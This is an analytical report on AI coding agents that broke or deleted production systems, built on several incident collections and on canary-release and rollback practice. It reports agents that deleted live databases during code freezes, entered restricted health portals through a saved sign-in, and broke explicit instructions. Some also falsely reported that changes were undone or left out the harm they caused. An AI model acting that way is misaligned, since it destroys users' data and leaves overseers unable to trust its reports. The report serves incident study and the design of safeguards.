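### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's online store had four severe incidents in a single week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices.

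Amazon links only one of them to an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed the tool's advice, which was drawn from an outdated wiki, so the error reached the store through the engineer's actions. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. That weakness would have mattered whatever caused the error.

Amazon does not say which incident this was, so the bad advice could have led to the six-hour outage or to a much smaller one. That week would add four AI failures to a catalogue of every incident in the press reports, but none to a catalogue limited to incidents where the AI made the change itself.

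The engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the wiki directly. But a page often has clues to its age, such as a date or a mention of a system that no longer exists, and a summary can leave them out.

### Production systems that agents deleted or broke

The other well-known cases involve smaller organisations. At DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the live systems with a single "terraform destroy" command. Terraform builds cloud systems from a written description and records everything it manages in a state file. The destroy command deletes everything listed in whichever state file is loaded. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, class the deletion as a "wrong target" failure, in which an agent acts on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. Google's disk-erasing program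 failed in a similar way, because its command was valid but covered far too much.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of SaaStr, a business community, during a code freeze (a period when nobody is supposed to make changes). The user had told the agent many times not to change anything without permission, but it had credentials for the live database and a task that seemed to require changing it. The agent also misreported what it had done. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

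A less famous case looks more like the outages in Google's table. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to patch a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. The developer told the agent to add code without modifying any. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had undone the change when it had not.

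The agent had also added a library without checking that it would work on Cloudflare Workers, and it pushed the code before the developer could review it. The live system crashed, and the developer had to roll it back in an emergency. This account comes from the developer's complaint. If it is accurate, a configuration change and a code change each broke the system, as such changes also do when people make them.

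More recent cases include security breaches as well as outages. In one, an OpenAI agent got into health portals run by the Australian government, which began investigating in September 2026. When Wang and colleagues recreated this incident as a test, agents entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. Nobody had to grant them special access because they used a sign-in that a person had left saved in the browser.

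### Five collections of agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued public reports from 2022 to early September 2026. Wang and colleagues searched the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then rebuilt many of them as tests. Al Hasan and Biswas collected complaints from GitHub issues, the public threads in which users report problems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied logs of everyday work with coding agents. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructed cases in which an agent crossed a boundary its user had relied on.

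| Collection | Size | Source of the cases | Who sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 records | 17 kinds of public source, such as security advisories and press reports | one person, checked by a second who could see the labels |
| Wang and colleagues | 199 incidents | six rounds of web searches | two language models, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 547 complaints | GitHub issues about 13 code models and tools | three people |
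| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes | 20,574 logged coding sessions | a language model |
| Yan | 30 episodes | GitHub issues about three coding agents | one person |

Their counts can't simply be added together, because the collections overlap. The first two both include the Replit deletion, and Al Hasan and Biswas and Yan both used complaints about Claude Code.

### Failures without an attacker

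Many agent incidents involve an attacker, who might hide instructions in a web page for the agent to follow. These incidents have little in common with outages caused by routine changes. Of the registry's 487 records, 92 are of failures without an attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm.

Only 38 of the 92 failures involve a generative AI agent that acted itself, the kind that might change a company's live systems, and 34 of those 38 did harm. Another 44 involve physical machines, such as robots, that do not use generative AI, which the registry also covers. In the remaining ten, the AI did not act itself, as when a person acted on its output.

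Wang and colleagues found 62 harmful incidents without an attacker, although their search began in 2025 and the registry's records go back to 2022. The definitions differ somewhat, but the gap in counts suggests that the registry misses many public cases. Neither collection can include incidents that companies did not disclose.

The researchers included an incident only if it had a confirmed source and an action the agent chose had caused the harm. They started with 253 reports, corrected 76 of them and found two that contradicted their own sources. According to the headline of one of these, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

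The researchers then gave each of the 199 eligible incidents a single root cause. In 82 incidents, the largest group, agents followed untrusted instructions. Another 27 involved unchecked authority, in which nothing limited a high-impact action or required confirmation. Goal overreach, in which an agent went beyond its task, also caused 27, and wrong targets caused 25.

The order changes for the 72 incidents that caused harm in ordinary use. (The rest were mainly attacks that researchers demonstrated and failures in AI companies' own tests.)

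| Root cause | All 199 incidents | 72 with harm in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | 25 | 23 |
| Disregard of an instruction | 8 | 7 |

The second column includes almost no cases of untrusted instructions because researchers demonstrated most of those attacks before anyone used them to do harm. It also includes fewer cases of goal overreach, since 21 of the 27 come from AI companies' tests. Wrong targets and unchecked authority together account for 61% of the harm in ordinary use. A company that planned its safeguards from the first column would focus on attacks and could neglect the causes most likely to produce an outage.

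Security tests can have the same bias. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case involves an attacker. Passing all of them therefore doesn't show that an agent will avoid mistakes of its own, such as deleting the wrong database.

The labels are fairly reliable. One of the researchers read 30 incidents and agreed with the models' root cause in all 30. But when a third model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without access to the first labels, its root cause matched the original in only 55 of them. The difference between 23 wrong targets and 21 cases of unchecked authority is therefore too small to mean much.

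The number of incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. The count could rise this much without agents becoming less reliable if people gave them six times as many tasks, or if reporters took more interest in their failures.

### Why 54% against 8% does not measure risk

The registry contains a comparison that readers could easily misuse. Among generative AI agents that acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% for approval-gated ones, which need a person's confirmation for important actions. It is tempting to conclude that approval makes agents nearly seven times safer. Kumar and colleagues reject this reading, and their own counts show why:

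| Kind of record | Approval-gated: harmful / all | Fully autonomous: harmful / all |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and attempts in ordinary use | 1 / 1 | 17 / 17 |
| Failures without an attacker | 1 / 1 | 13 / 16 |
| Security flaws that researchers disclosed to vendors | 0 / 13 | 1 / 20 |
| Research demonstrations | 0 / 10 | 1 / 6 |
| Total | 2 / 25 (8%) | 32 / 59 (54%) |

Within each row, the share of records involving harm is similar for approval-gated and autonomous agents. Almost every event in ordinary use did harm, because harm is usually what makes such an event public. Almost no disclosed flaw or demonstration did harm, because researchers try to avoid it. The totals differ because 23 of the 25 approval-gated records are flaws or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 autonomous ones.

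The 54% therefore depends on how many demonstrations researchers publish. If they published another 100 harmless demonstrations against autonomous agents, the harmful share would fall from 32 in 59 to 32 in 159, or 20%, even if no agent became safer.

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares across the whole registry as if every group had the same mix of record types, and got 45% for fully autonomous systems and 41% for approval-gated ones. This adjustment removes most of the gap, but the adjusted shares still don't measure risk, because the approval-gated figure depends heavily on three events in ordinary use and the mix of record types reflects what people chose to publish.

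The registry also omits the number of tasks agents carried out, just as some outage collections omit the number of changes. Autonomous agents caused 32 harmful incidents and approval-gated agents caused 2, but if the autonomous agents had carried out 100 times as many tasks, their rate of harmful incidents per task would be about one-sixth that of the approval-gated agents.

Another problem is that Kumar and colleagues coded autonomy by how independently an agent acted during the event, not by what its product was supposed to allow. They classed the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several commands without approval for each one. If a product normally asks for approval but fails to do so, the incident may therefore be classed in a more autonomous group. The approval-gated group would then leave out some of the ways approval fails.

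Requiring human approval might still reduce harm. When a person rejects a dangerous command, the incident it would have caused never enters the registry, and nobody publishes a report about the rejection. Measuring the effect would require data on how many commands people approved and rejected, and on the harm that followed.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

The collections mostly rely on a report's explanation without testing it. Wang and colleagues tested explanations by rebuilding 96 incidents offline in 108 versions. Most versions had a matched control, a nearly identical set-up without the hazard that the report blamed. In the Replit version, an agent had to fix a bug in a demonstration program whose tests used the live database. Running the tests, a normal way to check a fix, wiped the live records. In the control, the tests used a temporary database.

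Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. This supports the claim that the shared database made the deletion possible. It doesn't prove that the original agent deleted the data this way, because the researchers had to fill in details that the reports left out.

Across all the rebuilt incidents, five models from 2026 caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. The researchers put a hazard in every run, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday work. If one real task in 1,000 contained a comparable hazard and agents caused harm in a quarter of those tasks, one task in 4,000 would result in harm.

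Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. A company might therefore gain more by separating its test and live databases than by switching from one of these models to another. The 2% probably understates how much models matter in general, because all five were recent. Older or weaker models caused harm in another 23 rebuilt incidents where none of the five did.

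Agents often missed hazards revealed by output they had already read, such as a list of files with no content. This happened in 64 of 164 harmful runs by two of the models. The agents did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 runs.

The cloud-operations versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions were among the 12 that never reproduced the harm. The reports described the harmful commands but little of the earlier conversation or the output the agents had seen. Those missing details may have led the original agents to make these mistakes, so the failure to reproduce the harm is weak evidence that current agents would avoid them.

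### Complaints and ordinary sessions

Al Hasan and Biswas began with 16,586 GitHub issues about code models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety problems, and people confirmed 547 of the 789 selected. The researchers rated 326 of these (about 60%) as high or critical in severity. Of the confirmed incidents, 411 degraded a system and 170 caused data loss.

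Tang and colleagues studied 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to something it had done. They found, by contrast, that 90.5% of these episodes led only to extra effort for the developer or lost trust in the agent. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse.

The two studies disagree so sharply mainly because they selected their cases differently. A developer might correct an agent several times a day without filing a public complaint, but is likely to file one after losing weeks of work. The complaints are like postmortems, which companies write for incidents bad enough to justify the effort. The sessions also include small failures that people correct and forget.

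The session data also include the total number of sessions, so we can calculate a rate, which outage reports usually don't allow. Eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,870 sessions. At that rate, a company whose engineers run 500 sessions a day would have one roughly every four days.

This estimate could be far off in either direction. The language model that sorted the episodes matched human experts on the severity of damage in only 64% of a test sample. If 1% of the 1,361 episodes labelled as easy to reverse were hard to reverse, the count of 11 would more than double. The logs also omit any damage that a developer noticed later or repaired without mentioning it to the agent. The developers had agreed to publish their logs, so they may have kept their agents away from their most sensitive systems.

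Sessions in which developers worked from a command line are the most relevant to predictions about operations, because agents there tend to have broader tasks, such as deploying software. When agents did damage in these sessions, it reached external systems in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% in code editors. The hard-to-reverse episodes included agents finalising a release without confirmation and deleting work nobody had saved elsewhere.

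Of the episodes whose resolution is visible in the log, 91.5% needed the developer to push back, and the agent noticed and fixed the problem alone in only 3%. These figures are partly a result of the method, which finds episodes by looking for developers' objections. But they show that much of the protection came from a person reading along, and an agent that changes a live system overnight doesn't have that protection.

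### How users lose control and regain it

Yan examined what happens after an agent oversteps its limits. A script picked out the issues that looked most informative from 1,161 public ones, and Yan selected 30 episodes that documented what the user expected, what the agent did and how the user responded. The episodes came from Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

Only three episodes involved a control that the user understood correctly but that failed. In one, a developer wrote rules forbidding Gemini CLI to delete branches of a project's code. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice. In 17 other episodes, a control existed but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One user's safety rules loaded only when Claude Code opened a file with its built-in reading tool. The agent edited files through typed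 commands instead, so the rules never loaded, and a damaged file reached the backups before anyone noticed.

No user noticed a problem before the agent acted, and 16 noticed only after it had done damage. The first result is weak evidence of how alert users are, because Yan included only cases in which the agent had already acted or its controls had already changed. A user who spotted a dangerous command and refused it would not appear in the study.

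After users noticed the problem, their attempts to step in fully contained it in six episodes, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight. In the other eight, the user did not try to step in or the report did not give the result. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits that nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, then tried to undo its work with a command that can destroy unsaved changes, without checking whether there were any.

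Stopping an agent can also leave its user unsure what it has already done. In one Codex episode, part of the program reported an error although another part had completed the change. The error led the user to try again, which duplicated the work. Engineers face the same uncertainty after an outage when they cannot tell which changes reached which machines.

One person did all of Yan's coding, and the planned consistency check never took place. Each new batch of cases still contained new kinds of failure when Yan stopped. The study is therefore useful for finding ways control can fail, but the 17-to-3 split could be quite different in another sample.

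### Which mechanisms are familiar and which look new

Much of this resembles outages that people and conventional automation caused:

| Mechanism | Earlier outage | Agent case |
|---|---|---|
| Command covers the wrong machines or data | Google's program marked every small site for disk erasure | Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's live systems |
| More permission than the task needs | one Google engineer could change a setting on every system at once | Kiro could delete the environment of a customer-facing service |
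| Outdated information | AWS's Enactor put an old plan back into force | an AI tool took advice from an old wiki at Amazon |

In both groups, how serious a failure became also depended on whether there was a usable backup. When Google's automation wiped a database cluster, live copies elsewhere protected the data. In one of Yan's episodes, an agent deleted five project directories that had no backup. In the episode with the damaged file, the backup had the same damage.

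These similarities suggest that experience with outages caused by people is a good guide to the factors that contribute to outages caused by agents. For example, if test and live systems share a database, a person or an agent running the tests can wipe it. That experience is a poorer guide to triggers, because agents sometimes act in ways that the outage collections do not describe.

One example is breaking an explicit instruction. Al Hasan and Biswas found this in 221 of the 547 complaints they studied, more than any other failure, and it occurred in 38% of the episodes in the session logs. Wang and colleagues assigned it to only 7 of the 72 harmful incidents they studied, but they gave each incident a single root cause. If an agent deleted the wrong database after being told to change nothing, they might have classified the incident as a wrong target instead. The other two studies could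 record both failures.

People also ignore change freezes, and no outage collection counts how often, so we can't be certain that agents do it more. But the causes can differ. OpenClaw, an AI personal assistant, was told only to suggest which emails to delete. When its conversation grew too long, it condensed the earlier part and lost the instruction, then deleted more than 200 emails. The closest human equivalent is a bad handover between shifts, but an agent can lose an instruction mid-task with no one else involved.

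Agents can also replace a failed step with a more dangerous one. The agent that deleted the five directories had been trying to move them. When the move failed because the destination was not empty, it deleted the originals. A tired engineer might do the same, so this kind of failure is new mainly compared with conventional automation.

The most troubling difference for engineers who have to repair an outage is that agents often misreport their own work. They did so in 23% of the episodes in the session logs. In the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and one of OpenAI's models did so in 18 of 49. These results do not show that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Al Hasan and Biswas call unsupported claims that a task is complete "deception", but they say the label describes output, not intent.

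There is some evidence of improvement. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes per developer message fell, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. Both problems could still have become less common. For example, if the overall rate fell from 10 to 5 episodes per 100 messages and the share of false reports rose from 20% to 30%, false reports would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

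False reports from an agent can lengthen an outage even if their rate is modest. During the crash on Cloudflare Workers, the agent reported that its configuration change was gone when it was still in place. An engineer who believed this would have ruled out one of the real faults and searched elsewhere. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by using a program to inspect the files and databases after each run. Engineers can likewise compare the live settings with the last version known to work.

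## How far gradual release and rollback protect against agents' changes

A canary release compares machines that have a change with machines that don't, so it works the same way whether an engineer or an agent made the change. That makes it one of the most useful existing safeguards against agents' mistakes. But it works only for changes that can go to a few machines first, and several of the best-known agent outages began with commands that took effect everywhere at once.

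### From one machine to every region

Google calls the part of a service that receives the change the canary and the rest the control. The team first decides how much traffic the canary gets. *Making “Push on Green” a Reality* (Klein, Betser and Monroe, 2014) mentions shares of 1% or 0.1% at Google, while Amazon allows up to 10%. A larger share shows sooner whether the change is faulty, but exposes more customers if it is.

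The team then chooses what to compare. Google recommends about a dozen measures at most, starting with those that reflect problems for users, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it can rise without affecting users and so cause false alarms, and engineers tend to ignore or switch off a canary that keeps raising them.

The canary and the control should run at the same time. If a team replaces every machine on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, it can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of the day of the week. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* recommends starting a fresh group of machines on the old version alongside the canary, because machines that have been running for a while have had time to fill their caches. It also suggests testing the comparison on two identical versions, since any difference reported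 between them means the comparison is wrong.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the internal service Google uses to evaluate changes after a waiting period. The service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It needs at least five minutes of data and normally returns a pass or a fail. The release program then continues the release, rolls it back or alerts a person.

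Amazon repeats this process across its regions. An article by Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, which AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST, describes a typical schedule:

| Stage | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One box, at the start of each wave | one machine, with at most 10% of local requests | 1 hour |
| First wave | one region with few requests | 12 hours |
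| Second wave | one region with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| Later waves | three regions, then up to 12, then the rest | 2 to 4 hours each |

With extra waiting time inside each wave, a change takes four or five working days to reach every region. If an alarm goes off during the rollout, the system restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has started to respond. Settings go through the same stages as code. The system also holds back new releases at night, at weekends and while the service has a problem.

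The colleague who approves the pull request is the last person to look at the change, and usually nobody watches the release. If an agent could give that approval, the canary would be the main protection left.

When a fix is urgent, Amazon can shorten the waits, but only after some of its most senior engineers have examined the change. It also limits what else is in the pipeline at the time. A bank that installs emergency patches within hours, as some reportedly did in November 2026, gives up most of the protection that waiting provides.

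### The odds for a single change

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them, or 6,000 a minute, to the canary. Normally 0.1% of requests fail, so a healthy canary has about 6 failures a minute. A canary with a fault that raises the failure rate to 0.3% has about 18.

Both numbers vary by chance, so the team sets its alarm between them, at 12 failures. If failures are rare and independent, their counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the alarm will go off for about 2% of healthy changes and miss about 5% of changes with this fault. Real failures often come in bursts, for example when a network link drops for a few seconds, so the true false-alarm rate would probably be higher.

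During that minute the fault causes 12 extra failed requests, compared with 1,200 if every user had received the change. Most of the expected damage comes from faults the canary misses. If a missed fault reaches everyone and causes 1,200 extra failed requests in its first minute, the average across all faults is about 78, of which 66 come from the misses.

A second stage at 10% of traffic removes most of that. At this stage, the same fault causes about 180 failures a minute, compared with 60 for a healthy change, and random variation would almost never obscure so large a difference. A fault that slipped past the first stage would then cause only about 120 more failed requests, which lowers the average to about 19.

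Waiting longer also makes faults easier to detect. Over five minutes, the 1% canary would have about 30 failures if healthy and 90 if faulty. An alarm set at 55 failures would misclassify fewer than 1 in 1,000 healthy changes and fewer than 1 in 1,000 faulty ones, though each fault would cause 60 extra requests to fail instead of 12.

Canaries are much less effective for small services. At 10 requests a second, a 1% canary needs almost 17 hours to handle 6,000 requests. Sending it 10% of the traffic cuts this to under two hours but exposes ten times as many customers to the fault. Several of the reported agent outages happened at small organisations, where a canary would have been slow to detect subtle faults.

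Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation app Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Davidovič and Beyer write that Google's canary service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough for a postmortem, and that groups not using it have noticeably more postmortems. However, the groups that adopted it may also have been more careful in other ways. Google's team considered releasing some changes that had failed their canary tests as an experiment, but decided the result would be unclear because too many other factors affect the size of an outage.

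### When agents multiply the changes

With the one-minute rule, a team that makes 50 changes a day gets about one false alarm a day. If agents raise the number of changes to 500, the team gets about ten. If 2% of those changes contain the fault from the example, the team would get about 19 alarms a day, half of them false. The canary would also miss a faulty change about every two days, compared with every 18 days at 50 changes a day.

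Half the alarms were false at the lower volume too, but an engineer can investigate two alarms a day properly. With 19 a day, the engineer is tempted to assume that the canary is wrong. People at Google have disregarded failed canaries and released broken versions, and Davidovič and Beyer attribute many of these incidents to mistrust of complex automation.

Google's service learns what is normal for each program from past releases, so if someone keeps retrying a dangerous change, the service eventually accepts it. Davidovič and Beyer expect this risk to shrink as people learn to investigate a failure before trying again. An agent told to finish a release could retry it far more often than an engineer would, so a company would need to limit its attempts.

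More changes also create a queue for canaries. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, which limits a team to 288 five-minute canaries or 24 one-hour canaries a day. A team with 500 changes a day has to shorten its canaries, bundle several changes into each, or let them overlap.

Shorter canaries give more wrong results, as the example shows. Bundles fail more often than single changes because one faulty change makes the whole bundle fail. If 2% of changes are faulty, about a third of bundles of 20 contain at least one fault. The team would release 25 bundles a day and roll back about eight, which would undo some 155 good changes along with the 10 faulty ones. Somebody would then have to work out which changes were faulty.

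Overlapping canaries can also mislead engineers. Suppose one team at the shop tests a 200-millisecond timeout on checkout while another tests a new version of the stock service that takes 220 milliseconds to reply. Some of checkout's requests start to fail, although each change might have passed on its own. The engineers could roll back either change and conclude that it alone was at fault.

Klein and colleagues prevented this by locking releases so that only one could run at a time and the team could tell which release had caused a problem. They also considered a daily limit on releases, or a limit for each user, which would work just as well on an agent's account. Their service had already gone from 12–20 releases a month in 2012 to 160 in 2014, mainly by automating the steps. They report how much of the engineers' time was saved, but not whether the failure rate changed.

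When a team's alarm goes off at Amazon, the system rolls back all of the team's ongoing releases in that region, so nobody has to identify the faulty one first. This restores the service quickly, but it also reverts good releases, and it reverts more of them when agents have more releases in progress.

A company can make a very large number of deployments if it divides them among many separate services. AWS's *Amazon Builders' Library FAQs* mention more than 150 million deployments a year, or nearly five a second. If that total counts each region separately, one change could account for dozens of deployments. Even so, the figure suggests that the number of changes waiting for each canary matters more than the company's total.

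### Finding the faulty change among hundreds

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, could not avoid overlapping releases. It had more than 300 a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several on the same day. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe the system that Microsoft built to find the faulty ones:

1. It groups error messages into types of fault and looks for any type whose count differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations. The forecast uses the past 30 days.
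2. For each type, it checks which changes came shortly before the faults. A fault within an hour of a change counts most against that change, and faults that were already occurring before the change count in its favour.
3. It checks whether the faults and the change affected the same machines. It drops a change as a suspect if fewer than about 80% of the machines with the fault had recently received it.
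4. It weighs how many machines, clusters and customers the fault has affected, and decides whether to stop the release.

The third step can tell apart two changes made at the same time. Suppose one change went to machines 1 to 100, another went to machines 51 to 150, and faults appear on machines 1 to 100. The first change reached all the faulty machines and the second reached only half of them, so the first is the more likely cause. Adding this step raised the system's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) by 77%. A company with ten servers would have too little data to do the same.

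For the software on the machines that run customers' programs, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in 2018. Its precision was 92.4%, which implies about 13 false alarms. It stopped 99.2% of suspicious releases before production and the rest early in production.

The 99.2% covers only releases that Gandalf flagged, so it leaves out any fault that the system never detected. Li and colleagues report that no faulty release in this group caused a severe outage, but smaller faults could have got through. A fault caught before production can also still affect customers. In one case, customers reported problems in the pilot regions, which receive a change before production does.

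For a second group, the services that create and manage customers' machines, Li and colleagues report 39 alarms, two of them false, and two faults that the system missed. They give the recall, the share of real faults caught, as 99.8%. By the usual definition it would be 94.9%, because the system caught 37 of 39 real faults. The higher figure seems to come from counting the two misses as a share of all 1,200 or so releases, most of which had no fault to miss.

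A miss rate of about one in 20 is close to the one in the worked example, though two misses are too few to measure it precisely. If the rate stayed the same, a company whose agents made ten times as many faulty changes would miss ten times as many, even with a system as elaborate as Microsoft's.

Engineers also overrode Gandalf. When it stopped one release because of failures in another component, the team insisted that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to continue. Gandalf flagged the release again at the next stage. The team looked more closely and found a fault in its own change.

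### Faults that appear late or rarely

Some faults take longer to appear than any reasonable wait. After one update to Azure's network software, machines crashed 24 to 72 hours later. Gandalf connected the crashes to the update because one part of Gandalf examines a 30-day period. The update would have passed a one-hour canary. On Amazon's schedule, it would probably have spread beyond the first region before the first crash.

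A delay between a change and the failure it causes can also lead engineers to blame the wrong change. Another Azure update accidentally deleted an important folder. Nothing failed until a customer updated an operating system that needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed the faults to the customer's update. An agent that deletes a file by mistake could cause the same confusion, especially if it leaves the deletion out of its account of its work.

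Rare faults are hard to detect because they add few failures to those that occur anyway. Suppose a change breaks one request in 100,000 in the service from the worked example. The canary would have 6.06 failures a minute instead of 6. Detecting this as reliably as the larger fault would take about 16 days, yet a full release would fail 8,640 extra requests a day. Other faults never occur during the canary, such as the one triggered by blank policy fields in Google Cloud's outage of June 2025.

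Once engineers have found a fault, rollback helps only if the old version still works. Database changes are the usual reason it doesn't. Klein and colleagues describe a case at Google in which undoing a release also meant undoing a database change, which lost the data in a new column. Hilton recommends dividing such a change into three steps. The team first releases a version that adds no features but can handle both the old and new database structures, then changes the database, and then releases the feature that uses the new structure. Either release can then be undone without touching the database. If an agent did all three steps at once, engineers would have no safe version to return to.

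Hilton also advises teams that have not rolled back for a few weeks to do a practice rollback while the current version is healthy. This would be even more useful where agents make most of the changes, because engineers have fewer chances to learn how to undo them.

Restoring a setting also doesn't reverse what the system did in the meantime. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that modify themselves, and calls for procedures to compensate for effects that no rollback can undo. For example, if an agent has charged customers twice, restoring its old configuration stops further double charges, but somebody still has to refund the customers.

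The same paper proposes testing a new version of an agent as a canary, with limited traffic, permissions or workload. This matters because upgrading an agent may alter every change it makes afterwards. According to the paper, splitting the traffic is enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. But an agent that can delete things could do serious harm in its first task, however small its share of the work.

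### Actions that never reach the canary

How much protection an agent's action gets depends on whether it can go out in stages and whether anyone can undo it:

| Kind of action | What a canary does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Code or settings released in stages, with a fault that shows quickly | stops most faults while few users have the change | restore the old version |
| The same, with a slow or rare fault | often passes it | restore the old version, once somebody finds the fault |
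| Direct command to a live system, such as a restart | nothing | depends on the command |
| Deletion of data or of a whole environment | nothing | restore a copy, if one exists |
| Effect outside the system, such as a payment | at most limits the number | compensate the people affected |

The crash on Cloudflare Workers belongs in the first row. A failure to start is about the easiest fault for a canary to catch, but the agent had pushed its work straight to the live system. The language model's change from "break" to "continue" could also have gone out in stages, but a canary would have caught it only if the error-logging routine ran during the canary period.

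Most of the other well-known cases were deletions. Kiro deleted the environment of AWS Cost Explorer, Claude Code destroyed DataTalks.Club's systems and Replit's agent deleted SaaStr's database. At the software company PocketOS, an agent erased the live database and its backups with one call to the hosting provider, Railway, with no confirmation step, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. A canary would not have stopped these deletions, because none of them was a release. Amazon's store outage involving the outdated wiki can't be classified, because Amazon has not disclosed what the engineer changed.

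Deletions may dominate this list only because faults that a canary stops rarely make the news, so the list doesn't show what share of agents' mistakes would bypass a canary.

Amazon argues that the problem behind the Cost Explorer outage could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon is right as far as canaries are concerned, because an engineer who deleted the environment by hand would have bypassed them too. But an engineer might not have chosen to delete it. The amount of protection depends on the kind of action, and agents and people may differ in how often they choose unprotected kinds. Nobody has published a comparison.

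Even two deletions can differ in this way, as Railway's customers have found. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full, and broadened a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. In a later thread on the company's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had also lost a live database asked for the same kind of recovery. According to the reply, PocketOS's agent had deleted a storage volume, for which Railway keeps snapshots, whereas a command inside the database had deleted this customer's data. Railway's safeguard was designed only for the deletion of volumes.

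In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (2026), another customer, denseflux, reported that an agent had wiped a live database. Railway's automated reply said the company could not restore data after a user's actions, including those its agent takes on the user's behalf. These are individual forum complaints, but they show that customers can't assume every deletion is recoverable just because one widely reported deletion was.

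Companies can make more actions reversible. A 48-hour delay before a deletion lets a company cancel it, as long as somebody notices in time. A company could also take a database offline for a day before deleting it, so that anyone who still needed it would complain while the data still existed. AWS recommends feature flags because switching one off can replace a rollback. AWS also avoids changing several of a region's separate zones at once, and a company could apply the same rule to direct commands. If an agent could restart or delete machines in only one zone at a time, with a wait in between, its commands would go out in stages, much like a release.

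## Whether agents need safeguards that people do not

A canary release can't stop a deletion or a direct command to a live system, so a company that lets agents run such commands needs other safeguards. Most of these would work for engineers too. People disagree about whether to apply them to everyone, to agents alone, or only to actions that could do serious damage.

### Three positions

Amazon favours the same rules for people and agents. It said that any tool or manual action could have caused the Cost Explorer outage, and the remedy it announced, mandatory peer review for production access, is not specific to agents. The best argument for this position is that deleting an environment does the same damage whether a person or an agent does it. With uniform rules, a company also does not have to decide which changes count as an agent's, which is hard when an agent drafts a command and an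 engineer pastes it in.

Others want stricter rules for agents. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says agents must have their own identities, receive permissions only when they need them, and stay within rate limits written for agents. People must also be able to interrupt them at any point. The argument for these rules is that existing permissions rest on assumptions about people. For example, a company may let an engineer delete a live system because it expects the engineer to hesitate first.

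A third approach bases the rules on what an action could destroy. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), who work for Bluebear Security, a company with an interest in the subject, take this view in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*. They warn that people click through approval prompts when prompts appear everywhere, and want strong controls only "where authority becomes consequential". An agent could then restart a test program freely but would need permission to delete a production table. This approach is hard to apply because the danger of an action can change from hour to hour. In Google's example, moving traffic away from a group of machines is low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when the region is at its busiest.

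Companies can apply the same safeguards to people and agents and add further rules for agents alone, as Google does. Its agents can't run their own scripts to move traffic. They send a request to a separate program, which checks that enough capacity remains and enforces a global rate limit. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, this program treats requests from agents and humans the same way.

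### Agents as first responders

The choice of rules matters most when an agent is on call. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to alerts first and page an engineer only when they are stuck. He points out that companies set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers for minor problems. An agent could investigate a 3% slowdown that would not justify waking an engineer. Tane is building a company based on this idea.

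He suggests starting with the alert that everyone ignores. An agent with read access posts its diagnosis each time the alert fires, and after two weeks the team counts how often an engineer found something the agent had missed. This trial is safe and takes little effort, but a noisy alert makes it too easy to pass. If 98 of 100 alerts are false alarms, an agent that always answers "false alarm" will be right 98% of the time and miss both real problems.

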